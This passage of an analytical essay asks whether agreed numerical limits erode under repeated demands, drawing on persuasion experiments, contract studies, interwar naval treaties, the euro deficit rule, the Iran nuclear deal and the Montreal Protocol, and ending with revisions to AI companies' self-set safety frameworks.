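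In their second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. About 17% of people agreed when this was the only request, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Close to half agreed even when the first request had been to sign an unrelated petition about keeping California beautiful.

Later studies found much smaller effects. Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled more than 120 experimental groups in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the reverse. Their average effect corresponds to a correlation between 0.1 and 0.2, as does the average in a second meta-analysis by Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984). If half of all people agree to the large request, a correlation of 0.15 means that about 57% agree after a small request and 43% without one.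 The first Palo Alto experiment found an effect about twice as large. The meta-analyses give the better estimate, and they may still be too high if journals were less willing to publish studies that found no effect.

The opposite technique, making a large request before a smaller one, has done well in a recent test. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to volunteer for two years as counsellors to young offenders. All of them refused, and were then asked to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the second request. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 410 people on a campus in Cologne, in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*. They found almost the same pattern, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article from the Society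 for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Their further analyses supported the usual explanation, that people feel they owe a concession to someone who has just made one.

In these experiments, the person asking has no power over the person who answers and gains none from the first "yes", so any effect is separate from the bargaining strength that drives Fearon's model. A regulator who has granted one small exemption may be slightly more inclined to grant another, even to a company with no leverage. But the Cologne result is a reason to watch for a different sequence in negotiations over AI limits. A company asks for the repeal of a safety threshold, is refused, and settles for a looser threshold. The company has made only one real gain, and both sides may describe the result as a compromise.

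### Noticing gradual change

Arguments about erosion often assume that people miss slow changes. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) seemed to provide direct evidence for this. In the first study, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and judged estimates of how much money it held. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

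In the main part of the experiment, the jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by 40 cents a round, passed the 10% margin in round four, and reached $14 in round eleven. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates.

Participants had a reason to be lenient, because they earned 4% of every estimate they approved. The computer checked one approval in ten and deducted $5 if the estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, so participants who noticed the inflation could still expect to gain slightly by approving it. Both groups had the same incentive, so it can't explain a difference between them, but it does mean that an approval alone doesn't prove a participant missed the inflation.

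Across four studies, Gino and Bazerman reported that people were less likely to object when the estimates worsened gradually, partly because they did not notice. Bazerman has since withdrawn his support for the paper. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint work, he writes that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study and that it did not confirm the original results. He also writes that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. The FLoRA Replication Atlas page for the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* lists one attempt to replicate the paper and records it as a failure.

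The original effect size shouldn't be used to estimate anything about AI limits. But a failed replication doesn't prove that people notice gradual changes as readily as sudden ones, and studies of related behaviour disagree. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes research in which David Welsh and colleagues let people mark their own work and pay themselves from an envelope of cash. People cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions when the opportunities to cheat started small and grew. But PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) covers four studies in which people were more likely to pay a bribe when the chance came suddenly than when they approached it in steps. Perhaps one large offence is easier to excuse than a series of smaller ones. Both sets of studies are about people's own conduct,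 whereas a regulator or treaty partner has to judge someone else's.

Salami tactics can work even on someone who notices every step, as they do on the parents in Schelling's example. A party to a compute agreement might likewise understand that a limit is being eroded and still do nothing.

The correct answer for the jar also stayed the same throughout, so every increase in the estimate was a mistake. An observer trained to object to all gradual change would do well in the penny experiment but would also block justified revisions of an AI limit.

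### An existing contract as a reference point

None of these experiments begins with an agreement that one side wants to change. Economists have studied that situation using a theory by Oliver Hart and John Moore, in which a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. A party that gets less than it feels entitled to retaliates by doing the job badly, in ways that no court could punish.

Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested the theory in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011). Buyers chose between a contract with a fixed price and one with a range of prices. The seller's costs were usually low but sometimes high, and a fixed price could leave the two unable to trade when they were high. A range let the buyer pick a suitable price after learning the costs. The seller could then deliver poor quality, which cost the seller a little and the buyer much more. When costs were low,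 sellers delivered poor quality about a quarter of the time under contracts with a price range and about 6% of the time under fixed-price contracts.

Hart and Moore argue that a seller whose contract sets a price range hopes for the top of it and feels cheated if the buyer pays the bottom. A fixed price leaves less room for that disappointment. An AI limit written as a single number might likewise cause less resentment than a range to be settled later, but it would also fail when circumstances change, as fixed-price contracts do.

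Björn Bartling and Klaus Schmidt's *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations* (2015) comes closest to testing whether an agreement restrains later demands. Some pairs of buyers and sellers had a contract that no longer suited them, and the seller named a price for changing it. Other pairs had no contract but faced the same payoffs and the same alternatives if talks failed. A purely calculating seller would ask for the same amount in both situations.

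Sellers with a contract asked for markups over cost that were 45% lower than those sought by sellers without one. Buyers were also more likely to reject a given markup if they already had a contract. The disagreement outcome cannot explain either effect, because it was the same for everyone.

Part of the restraint may come from a dislike of going back on one's word. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2016) models and tests agreements between people who are honest but find it hard to resist temptation. If people behave roughly this way, an agreed limit should hold well against small temptations but badly against large ones, such as the prospect of a decisive lead in AI.

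Sellers in Bartling and Schmidt's experiment still asked for more than half of the markup they would otherwise have wanted, and they asked only once. If the parties treat a renegotiated contract as the new starting point, they would show restraint relative to the new limit rather than the original one. Five successive requests for a 10% increase would then each seem modest, although the total increase is 61%. Measuring each change against the original limit would reveal the total, but the experiment can't show whether doing so would also make people ask for less.

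### From students to governments and companies

A single experiment is modest evidence, even about people like its participants. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018. In 151 cases (55%), the new result was statistically significant and in the original direction. The bargaining and contract experiments come from the same period and broad area of research, so it would be reasonable to trust the direction of their results more than the exact percentages.

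Tingley argues that the prospect of future dealings should affect political leaders in the same direction as students, and that experienced negotiators might come closer to the theory's predictions. That seems plausible, but his students earned about $20 for an hour's work and never knew who their opponents were. A government that gives way on a compute cap does so in front of every other country it negotiates with. Unlike the students, it therefore has a reputation to protect by refusing small demands.

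Unlike an individual relying on memory, a ministry or a company's legal department also keeps the original text, and a lawyer can compare it with the latest draft in an afternoon. This makes it less likely that a limit will drift without anyone noticing, though the person who notices may have no authority to object, or may work for the part of the organisation that wants the change. Gino and Bazerman use the example of an accountant whose firm collects tens of millions of dollars a year from the client whose books he checks. That conflict of interest is real whether or not their experiment holds up, and an AI company's safety staff face a similar one when a release is worth billions.

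Internal factions make it still harder to apply results about individuals to governments. A person who agrees to a small request may come to see herself as helpful and agree to a larger one, but a government has no single self-image. One ministry may want to keep an AI limit while another wants to trade it for better terms on something else, and an election can put different people in charge between the first demand and the second. A concession can strengthen the officials who favoured it, or embarrass them and get them replaced by a tougher team. An experiment with two students can't show which outcome is more likely.

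The experiments are also short. Freedman and Fraser made two requests, Tingley's game had one shift in power, and Bartling and Schmidt's pairs renegotiated once. A test of the repeated-demand pattern would have to follow the same parties through several rounds in which each concession made the next demand easier to press.

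## What happened to numerical limits in other agreements

Laboratory games last an hour or two, but governments have lived under numerical limits for decades, and the same parties have sometimes renegotiated a limit several times. Four cases are well documented: limits on warship tonnage between the world wars, budget deficits in the euro area, Iran's enriched uranium, and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The ozone limits offer a contrast because governments kept tightening them.

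### Warship tonnage and Japan's demand for parity

In 1922 five naval powers agreed in Washington to cap the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The official text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), gives 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy. Japan accepted 60% of the American allowance for both capital ships and aircraft carriers. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches.

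Japan had reasons to accept a lower tonnage limit than the United States and Britain. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would also have to shrink their fleet, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States and Britain also promised to build no new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. Their larger fleets would have had to fight Japan far from a dockyard, so Japan was not necessarily weaker in the western Pacific, even though it had less total tonnage.

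The Washington Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and guns of 8 inches or less but did not cap the number of cruisers, and the powers were soon competing in ships of that size. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan capped cruisers and smaller warships as well. Japan had asked for 70% of American strength. The table uses the tonnages in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

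| Class of ship | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four classes | 526,200 | 367,050 | 70% |

Even the 60% for heavy cruisers was more generous to Japan than it looks. The United States planned to have only 150,000 tons by 1935 and agreed to delay the rest, so for a time Japan's allowance would equal 72% of the American tonnage built.

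By 1934 Japan was asking for equality through a "common upper limit", a single total that every navy could build up to. An American account in the online library ibiblio describes this as changing the ratio from 5-5-3 to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. The sequence of 60%, 70% and then 100% looks like the repeated-demand pattern, but this time the other powers refused.

In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Davis set out the American reasons for refusing Japan an equal fleet in January 1936. The United States had been willing to consider evidence that the existing fleet strengths were unfair, but the discussion had strengthened its view that they were not. Davis argued that a country's security also depends on its distance from other powers, its land and air forces, and the possessions it has to defend, so equal fleets would give a well-placed country far more than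 it needed for defence. Japan's delegates walked out the same day, and their spokesman blamed the other powers for refusing equality, according to newspaper reports in Papers Past's *Japan Withdraws*. Japan had already given notice to end the Washington Treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

Japan's demands grew after it won an earlier concession, but it was not the stronger party. American and British leaders expected to win any arms race, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, so they could let the talks fail. Many Japanese naval officers thought the 1930 London figures too low and attacked their government for accepting them, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, later that year. Opponents of naval limits then gained influence in Tokyo. The 1934 demand probably owed more to them than to any strength Japan gained from the few thousand extra tons of cruisers it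 won in 1930.

The powers had also loosened the limits in practice before Japan left. Finke notes that several parties broke the Washington Treaty, some only in spirit and others outright. Much of this involved how they counted tonnage. A ship's "standard displacement" excluded its fuel and reserve boiler water, and a government could declare a figure that was too low, with no inspectors to check it.

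### A naval limit designed to rise

In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without the old ratios. The treaty, reproduced on NavWeaps as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, kept the 35,000-ton limit for a capital ship and lowered the maximum gun size from 16 inches to 14. The gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers had not agreed to the smaller size by 1 April 1937. If a country outside the treaty built ships above the limits, a member could also exceed them as far as its security required, after explaining its plans, consulting the other members and waiting three months.

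The parties used both clauses. Japan did not agree to 14 inches, so the limit rose to 16. Japan then refused to say what it was building, and in 1938 the parties raised the tonnage limit by 29%, to 45,000. They had guessed correctly that Japan was building something large, as it had secretly laid down the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

The members used these relaxation conditions because the danger had really changed, but the conditions still had drawbacks. Britain had pressed for the smaller gun, largely to save money, and it laid down two battleships with 14-inch guns before the limit rose, according to Navy General Board. A government that expects a limit to rise soon has a reason to delay its own compliance. Such a clause also gives a country outside the agreement considerable influence over the members' limit, since that country's building programme determines whether the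 limit rises.

### Germany's submarines

The Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany from having submarines after the First World War. In June 1935 Britain accepted a German offer to limit Germany's fleet to 35% of the British Commonwealth's total naval tonnage. Both governments called this "permanent and definite" in the *Exchange of notes between the United Kingdom and Germany regarding the Limitation* (1935). They limited German submarines separately, to 45% of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage. Germany could raise this to 100% if it believed circumstances required it, after giving notice and holding a "friendly discussion".

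Germany gave notice in December 1938. British and German naval staff met in Berlin on 30 December, and Germany then told Britain that it would build up to equality gradually (government statement to Parliament, Hansard 1939). A newspaper report in Papers Past said that critics in 1935 had attacked the submarine clause as a concession made to secure an otherwise satisfactory agreement, but that Germany was acting strictly within its rights.

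Less than three months after the two governments announced the outcome, Germany ended the whole agreement. *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* (WW2DB) argued that a British policy of "encirclement" had removed the agreement's basis. The British reply, *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (WW2DB, 1939), pointed out that the agreement gave neither side the right to end it alone, and that Germany had not asked for consultations first.

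In under four years, the limit on German submarines rose from zero to 45%, then to 100%, and then disappeared. This is closer to the repeated-demand pattern than Japan's case. Germany had a much smaller navy, but its disagreement outcome was better than its size suggests. It had already begun to rearm openly, and Britain, which also had to worry about Japan and Italy, had no easy way to stop it. Evidence played little part because the submarine clause let Germany judge its own needs. Britain was entitled to discuss an increase but not to refuse it.

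Conceding may not have made Britain much less safe, though. Germany had only 57 submarines when war began in September 1939, and its fleet never came near the 35% limit. Shipyard capacity limited it more than the agreement did. A compute cap set well above what a country can build in the next few years would similarly do little to constrain it in that period, and its partners would learn very little from its perfect record of compliance.

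### The euro area's 3% deficit limit

Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, governments preparing to share a currency agreed to reference values of 3% of GDP for the annual budget deficit and 60% for total debt. The two figures are connected because if a government borrows a share d of GDP every year and the economy grows at a rate g in money terms, its debt eventually settles near d/g of GDP. A 3% deficit leads to debt of 60% if growth is 5%, but 100% if growth is 3%. Slower growth can therefore weaken a fixed deficit limit, much as better algorithms weaken a compute cap.

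In 1997 governments added the Stability and Growth Pact, largely at Germany's insistence. A euro country that repeatedly failed to correct an excessive deficit could be required to deposit up to 0.5% of its GDP, which could then become a fine. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed each step, but the other countries' finance ministers had to approve it.

The first concession went to Germany. As its deficit approached 3% of GDP in early 2002, the Commission proposed a formal warning, but ministers dropped it in return for German promises. Germany then ran deficits of nearly 4% in 2002 and 2003. France went over 3% in 2002 and reached about 4% the next year. In November 2003 the Commission asked ministers to put both countries on formal notice, the last stage before sanctions.

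The voting rules strongly protected France and Germany. The twelve euro countries had 70 weighted votes. A country could not vote on its own case, which left 60, and the Commission's proposal needed 40 to pass. In the vote on France, Germany and Italy together held 20, so they needed only one more country, of any size, to block the measure. France and Italy also held 20 in the vote on Germany. Both proposals failed, and ministers suspended the procedures in exchange for promises of smaller budget cuts than the Commission had wanted.

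The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension because ministers had departed from the legal procedure. But the court could not make them adopt the measures they had voted down, and neither country ever paid a penalty.

In 2005 governments rewrote the pact but kept the 3% deficit limit. Under the old rules, a recession normally excused a larger deficit if GDP fell by at least 2% in a year, and a government had to make a special case if the fall was smaller. After the reform, any annual contraction could justify a larger deficit, as could a long period of very low growth. Ministers also had to weigh a longer list of other factors, including the cost of European unification, a provision that helped Germany. A country could get two years instead of one to correct its deficit, and more time if the economy did worse than expected.

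Large countries won three concessions in three years, partly through their voting strength, and these fit the first four questions well. Portugal, by contrast, had far fewer votes and fewer allies who might soon need the same favour. Its deficit was above 4% of GDP in 2001, ministers opened a procedure against it in 2002, and it brought the deficit back under 3% with the help of one-off measures.

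It is much harder to say whether the reform came from leverage or evidence. Economists had long warned that forcing a government to cut spending in a slump could make the slump worse. Romano Prodi, the Commission's own president, called the pact "stupid" in October 2002, a year before the vote on France and Germany. So the case for a more flexible rule was public and could be checked before the crucial demand. But it succeeded only once the two largest countries needed such a rule. I think the 2005 reform was partly justified and that leverage determined when it happened.

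Later changes made the rules stricter in some ways and looser in others. After the debt crisis, governments agreed in 2011 that some proposed sanctions would pass unless a qualified majority of ministers voted against them. But in 2016 ministers accepted fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, and in 2025 many countries obtained temporary permission for extra defence spending. By the end of 2025 no country had paid a fine for running an excessive deficit, although the 3% limit was still in the rules.

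### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, the level used in power stations, compared with the roughly 90% needed for weapons. Over the same period it would hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium. Iran also agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100.

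Iran carried out most of its side of the deal at the start. By January 2016 it had shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium abroad, removed the extra centrifuges, and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. This exposed it to something like hold-up, because Iran could not quickly undo these steps, while an American president could restore sanctions with a signature.

The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was within its main limits. Two weeks later the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, published twelve demands, including that Iran end all enrichment, stop work on nuclear-capable missiles, withdraw from Syria and stop supporting armed groups such as Hezbollah. By November the United States had restored the sanctions it had lifted under the deal.

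Iran kept to the limits for another year, then broke them in stages. It exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019, and by January 2020 it had said it would no longer limit its centrifuges. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. Unlike most states that use salami tactics, Iran announced each step and offered to reverse it if sanctions relief returned. Each step also improved its position if no deal was reached, because enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade.

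| | Limit agreed in 2015 | IAEA estimate for mid-June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | about 9,875 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | none | about 441 kg |

The American demands of 2018 match the repeated-demand pattern on all five questions. The United States was much stronger, Iran had already made large concessions, and the new demands went well beyond the old ones. Israel published documents on Iran's past weapons work shortly before the withdrawal, but the IAEA had already described much of that work in 2015. The other American complaints, about missiles and expiring limits, concerned things everyone knew about when they signed.

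The United States wanted tighter limits on Iran's nuclear program, but the limits became looser because Iran would not accept the new terms. A stronger party can undo a limit by demanding stricter terms than the other party will accept. In an AI agreement, even a government that wants a lower cap could end up loosening it.

The deal also had an unusual safeguard, known as snapback. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a participant could report "significant non-performance" by Iran, and the earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Council passed a new resolution within 30 days to keep the relief in place. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so members friendly to Iran could not use their own vetoes to block the sanctions, as they normally could.

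The United States tried to use snapback, the power to restore UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2020, but thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members held that it had lost the right by leaving the 2015 nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before the power expired. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief got only four votes, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, though Iran, Russia and China said the step had no legal force.

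Snapback got around a veto but did not restore the limits. Iran had been exceeding them for six years, and by September 2025 Israel and the United States had bombed its enrichment sites and inspectors could no longer verify where the 60% uranium was. Snapback was also poorly suited to small breaches, because it could be used only once and only at full strength. The European governments had delayed using it partly because it would have ended what was left of the deal.

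### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, two years after British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Its best-known limits apply to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The parties tightened those limits twice in five years.

| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs in developed countries |
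|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% below the 1986 level from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | complete phase-out by 1996 |

They did this through an adjustment procedure. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists review the evidence at least every four years. The parties can then change the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers. They decide by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote that also needs majorities among both developed and developing countries. The change takes effect six months after official notice and binds every party without further ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties have always agreed on adjustments by consensus. Finke finds that no country has left the protocol.

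On the first four questions, the protocol looks much like the other cases. The parties had agreed a limit, powerful countries (including the United States) wanted to change it, others had already made concessions, and the demands continued. The protocol differs on the fifth question. A 1988 review found ozone loss outside Antarctica as well, and later reviews were scheduled whether or not any party wanted a change. Scientists with no stake in CFCs could check the measurements.

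Good evidence doesn't guarantee that governments will act, though, and tightening the Montreal Protocol's limits was unusually cheap. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports official American estimates that put the cost to the United States at $21 billion and the benefit at $3,575 billion. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the United States would have gained benefits of $1,363 billion by doing so. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) argue in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* that countries would have made roughly the same early cuts anyway, out of self-interest. If they are right, the treaty's first limits mostly recorded decisions that governments had already made.

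Companies' interests also changed. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making them. It had substitutes to sell, and as more companies invested in substitutes, more of them stood to gain from an earlier phase-out. This is Fearon's mechanism in reverse, because each tightening made the next one easier to win.

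Cheap substitutes better explain the speed of the cuts, but trade measures and funding better explain why nearly every country joined. From 1990 members banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and they later restricted trade in some products that contained them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these measures gave governments a reason to join, because once enough countries were members, staying outside meant losing markets and supplies. A fund set up in 1990 also paid developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

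Methyl bromide, a pesticide covered by the same protocol, provides a rough test of this. Developed countries were due to end most uses by 2005, under the same procedure and trade measures, but some farmers had no good substitute. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The exemptions then shrank to almost nothing over roughly a decade as growers found alternatives. So even under this protocol, a powerful country won a looser limit when compliance was expensive, but that concession did not lead to bigger ones.

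A compute cap has no obvious equivalent of the CFC substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant does the same job with less harm to the ozone layer, but a developer who makes up for missing compute with better algorithms may end up with the same dangerous model.

### Less famous agreements

All four cases are famous, and people write more about agreements that fail or succeed dramatically than about those that continue uneventfully. Larger samples of agreements give some idea of how common renegotiation is.

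The World Bank economist J. Luis Guasch collected data on more than 1,000 infrastructure concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean for *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004). In a concession, a government lets a company run something like a water system or a toll road, often for decades, under agreed prices and investment targets. Guasch found that the parties had renegotiated 30% of the contracts, or about 42% excluding telecommunications, counting only substantial changes that the contract had not provided for.

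| Sector | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 10% |
| Transport | 55% |
| Water | 74% |

Renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award, and 1.6 years after it in water. Companies requested 61% of the renegotiations, governments 26%, and both together the rest. The results tended to favour the company. Prices rose in 62% of renegotiations, and the company's investment obligations were delayed in 69%. In Buenos Aires, the company that won the water concession had promised to cut prices by 26.9%. It got a 13.5% increase in 1994, about a year after it took over, and a broad renegotiation in 1997.

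Some of these renegotiations were probably hold-up, because a government can't easily replace the company that runs its water system. But economic crises made some of the original terms unworkable, and Guasch's totals don't separate those cases from opportunism or show how often one compromise led to another. Parties renegotiated 17% of the concession contracts awarded where a regulator already existed and 61% of those awarded where none did. Countries with regulators probably differed in other ways too, so regulators may account for only part of the gap.

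Treaties between states seem to be reopened less often. Most of the more than 2,000 bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors, have never been renegotiated. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (2018), Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson found that governments were more likely to renegotiate after investors had brought claims against them. They interpret this as governments learning what they had signed. Renegotiating for that reason is closer to justified revision than to extraction, although a government that has just been sued also has an interest in weaker obligations.

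These samples suggest that renegotiation is common when one side depends on the other for an essential service, and fairly rare when a treaty requires little of its parties day to day. An AI limit could resemble either case. A compute cap that stops a company from releasing its next product would face pressure for renegotiation every few months.

### Why some limits lasted

| Case | Was the party seeking change stronger? | Had the other side already conceded? | Did demands continue or grow? | Leverage or evidence? |
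|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and naval parity | No | Yes | Yes | Claims about security that the others examined and rejected |
| German submarines | Partly | Yes | Yes | Leverage |
| France, Germany and the deficit limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 2005 | Both |
| American demands on Iran | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leverage |
| Tightening of the ozone limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly evidence |

The strongest countries expected to gain from obeying the ozone limits, even at a stricter level. By contrast, Germany wanted more submarines, and France and Germany wanted larger deficits than the pact allowed. Under the Iran deal, the United States came to prefer sanctions to the limits it had negotiated. Whether a limit lasts seems to depend more on a powerful party's continued interest in it than on its wording.

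It also mattered who decided whether a change was justified. Germany judged its own need for submarines. Finance ministers ruled on colleagues who might soon rule on them. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments still made the decision, but only after outside experts had published an assessment on a fixed schedule. Guasch's figures on regulators are consistent with this.

Four agreements are too few to establish either explanation. Three of them loosened or broke down, and one, the ozone agreement, grew stricter. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the outcome, and each agreement has it or lacks it as if by the toss of a coin. The chance that this feature perfectly separates the ozone agreement from the other three is 2 in 16, or one in eight. Historians can easily think of ten differences between an agreement on refrigerants and one on battleships, and if they try ten such features,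 the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 74%.

These verdicts also depend on when they are made. In 1930 the Washington Treaty looked like a success, and the powers were extending it to new classes of ship. In 2017 the Iran deal was holding. Comparisons within a single agreement are somewhat safer, because the treaty and most of the parties stay the same. Comparing CFCs with methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol suggests that cheap alternatives help a limit survive, and comparing Portugal with France under the Stability and Growth Pact suggests that powerful countries get easier treatment. Each comparison still covers only two cases.

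## Safety thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

No treaty caps training compute yet, so the fullest record of how AI limits change comes from the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and had issued nine versions of it by July 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also published frameworks.

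### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The original set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

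The second version, in October 2024, kept that commitment but loosened several rules around it. The 2023 text required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. The new version required only more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought this ability needed the stricter safeguards at the levels it had first considered. The company also lengthened the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and dropped a requirement for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. It tightened the policy in one respect, by adding a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research.

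Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that it had fallen short of two of the rules it relaxed. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It argues that rushing tests makes them worse and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. Both explanations are plausible, and a three-day delay hardly matters. But Anthropic could relax these rules without another party's consent, whereas a supplier that missed a contract deadline would have to ask the customer before moving it.

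Anthropic made two smaller updates in 2025. In March, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models. The standard's scope had excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now excluded theft by any sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the standard.

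### The end of the unilateral pause pledge

By early 2026 the threshold for AI research was close to taking effect. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold.

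Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The remaining pause pledge depends on competitors and covers only "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

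| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
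| At least one of those competitors has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not spell out the third case, but the other two imply that a single careless competitor is enough to remove the promise, much as Japan's shipbuilding determined the limits for the members of the 1936 naval treaty. Those members had to consult each other first, whereas Anthropic has to publish an analysis of its competitors if it relies on an argument about them. If that argument plays a major part, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, must also approve the decision.

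The new policy did add some requirements. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, have outsiders review it. It must also keep a public list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Outsiders therefore learn more about the risks Anthropic is taking but have fewer commitments to hold it to.

### Moving the thresholds themselves

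Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. One update made explicit that the company could still pause in situations the policy doesn't cover, and another gave the trust power to request outside reviews. The other two changed threshold definitions.

In February, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered models able to "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately funded teams with expert support. Under the wording adopted in May, a model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such work requires. It would have to let a well-funded team do what the team could otherwise do only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that helped experts a great deal without replacing any of them could therefore have crossed the February threshold but not the May one. The update also made the threshold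 easier to cross in one respect, because the weapon previously had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and comparable damage is now enough.

The July update, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), redefined the threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress as a whole runs at double its previous rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold.

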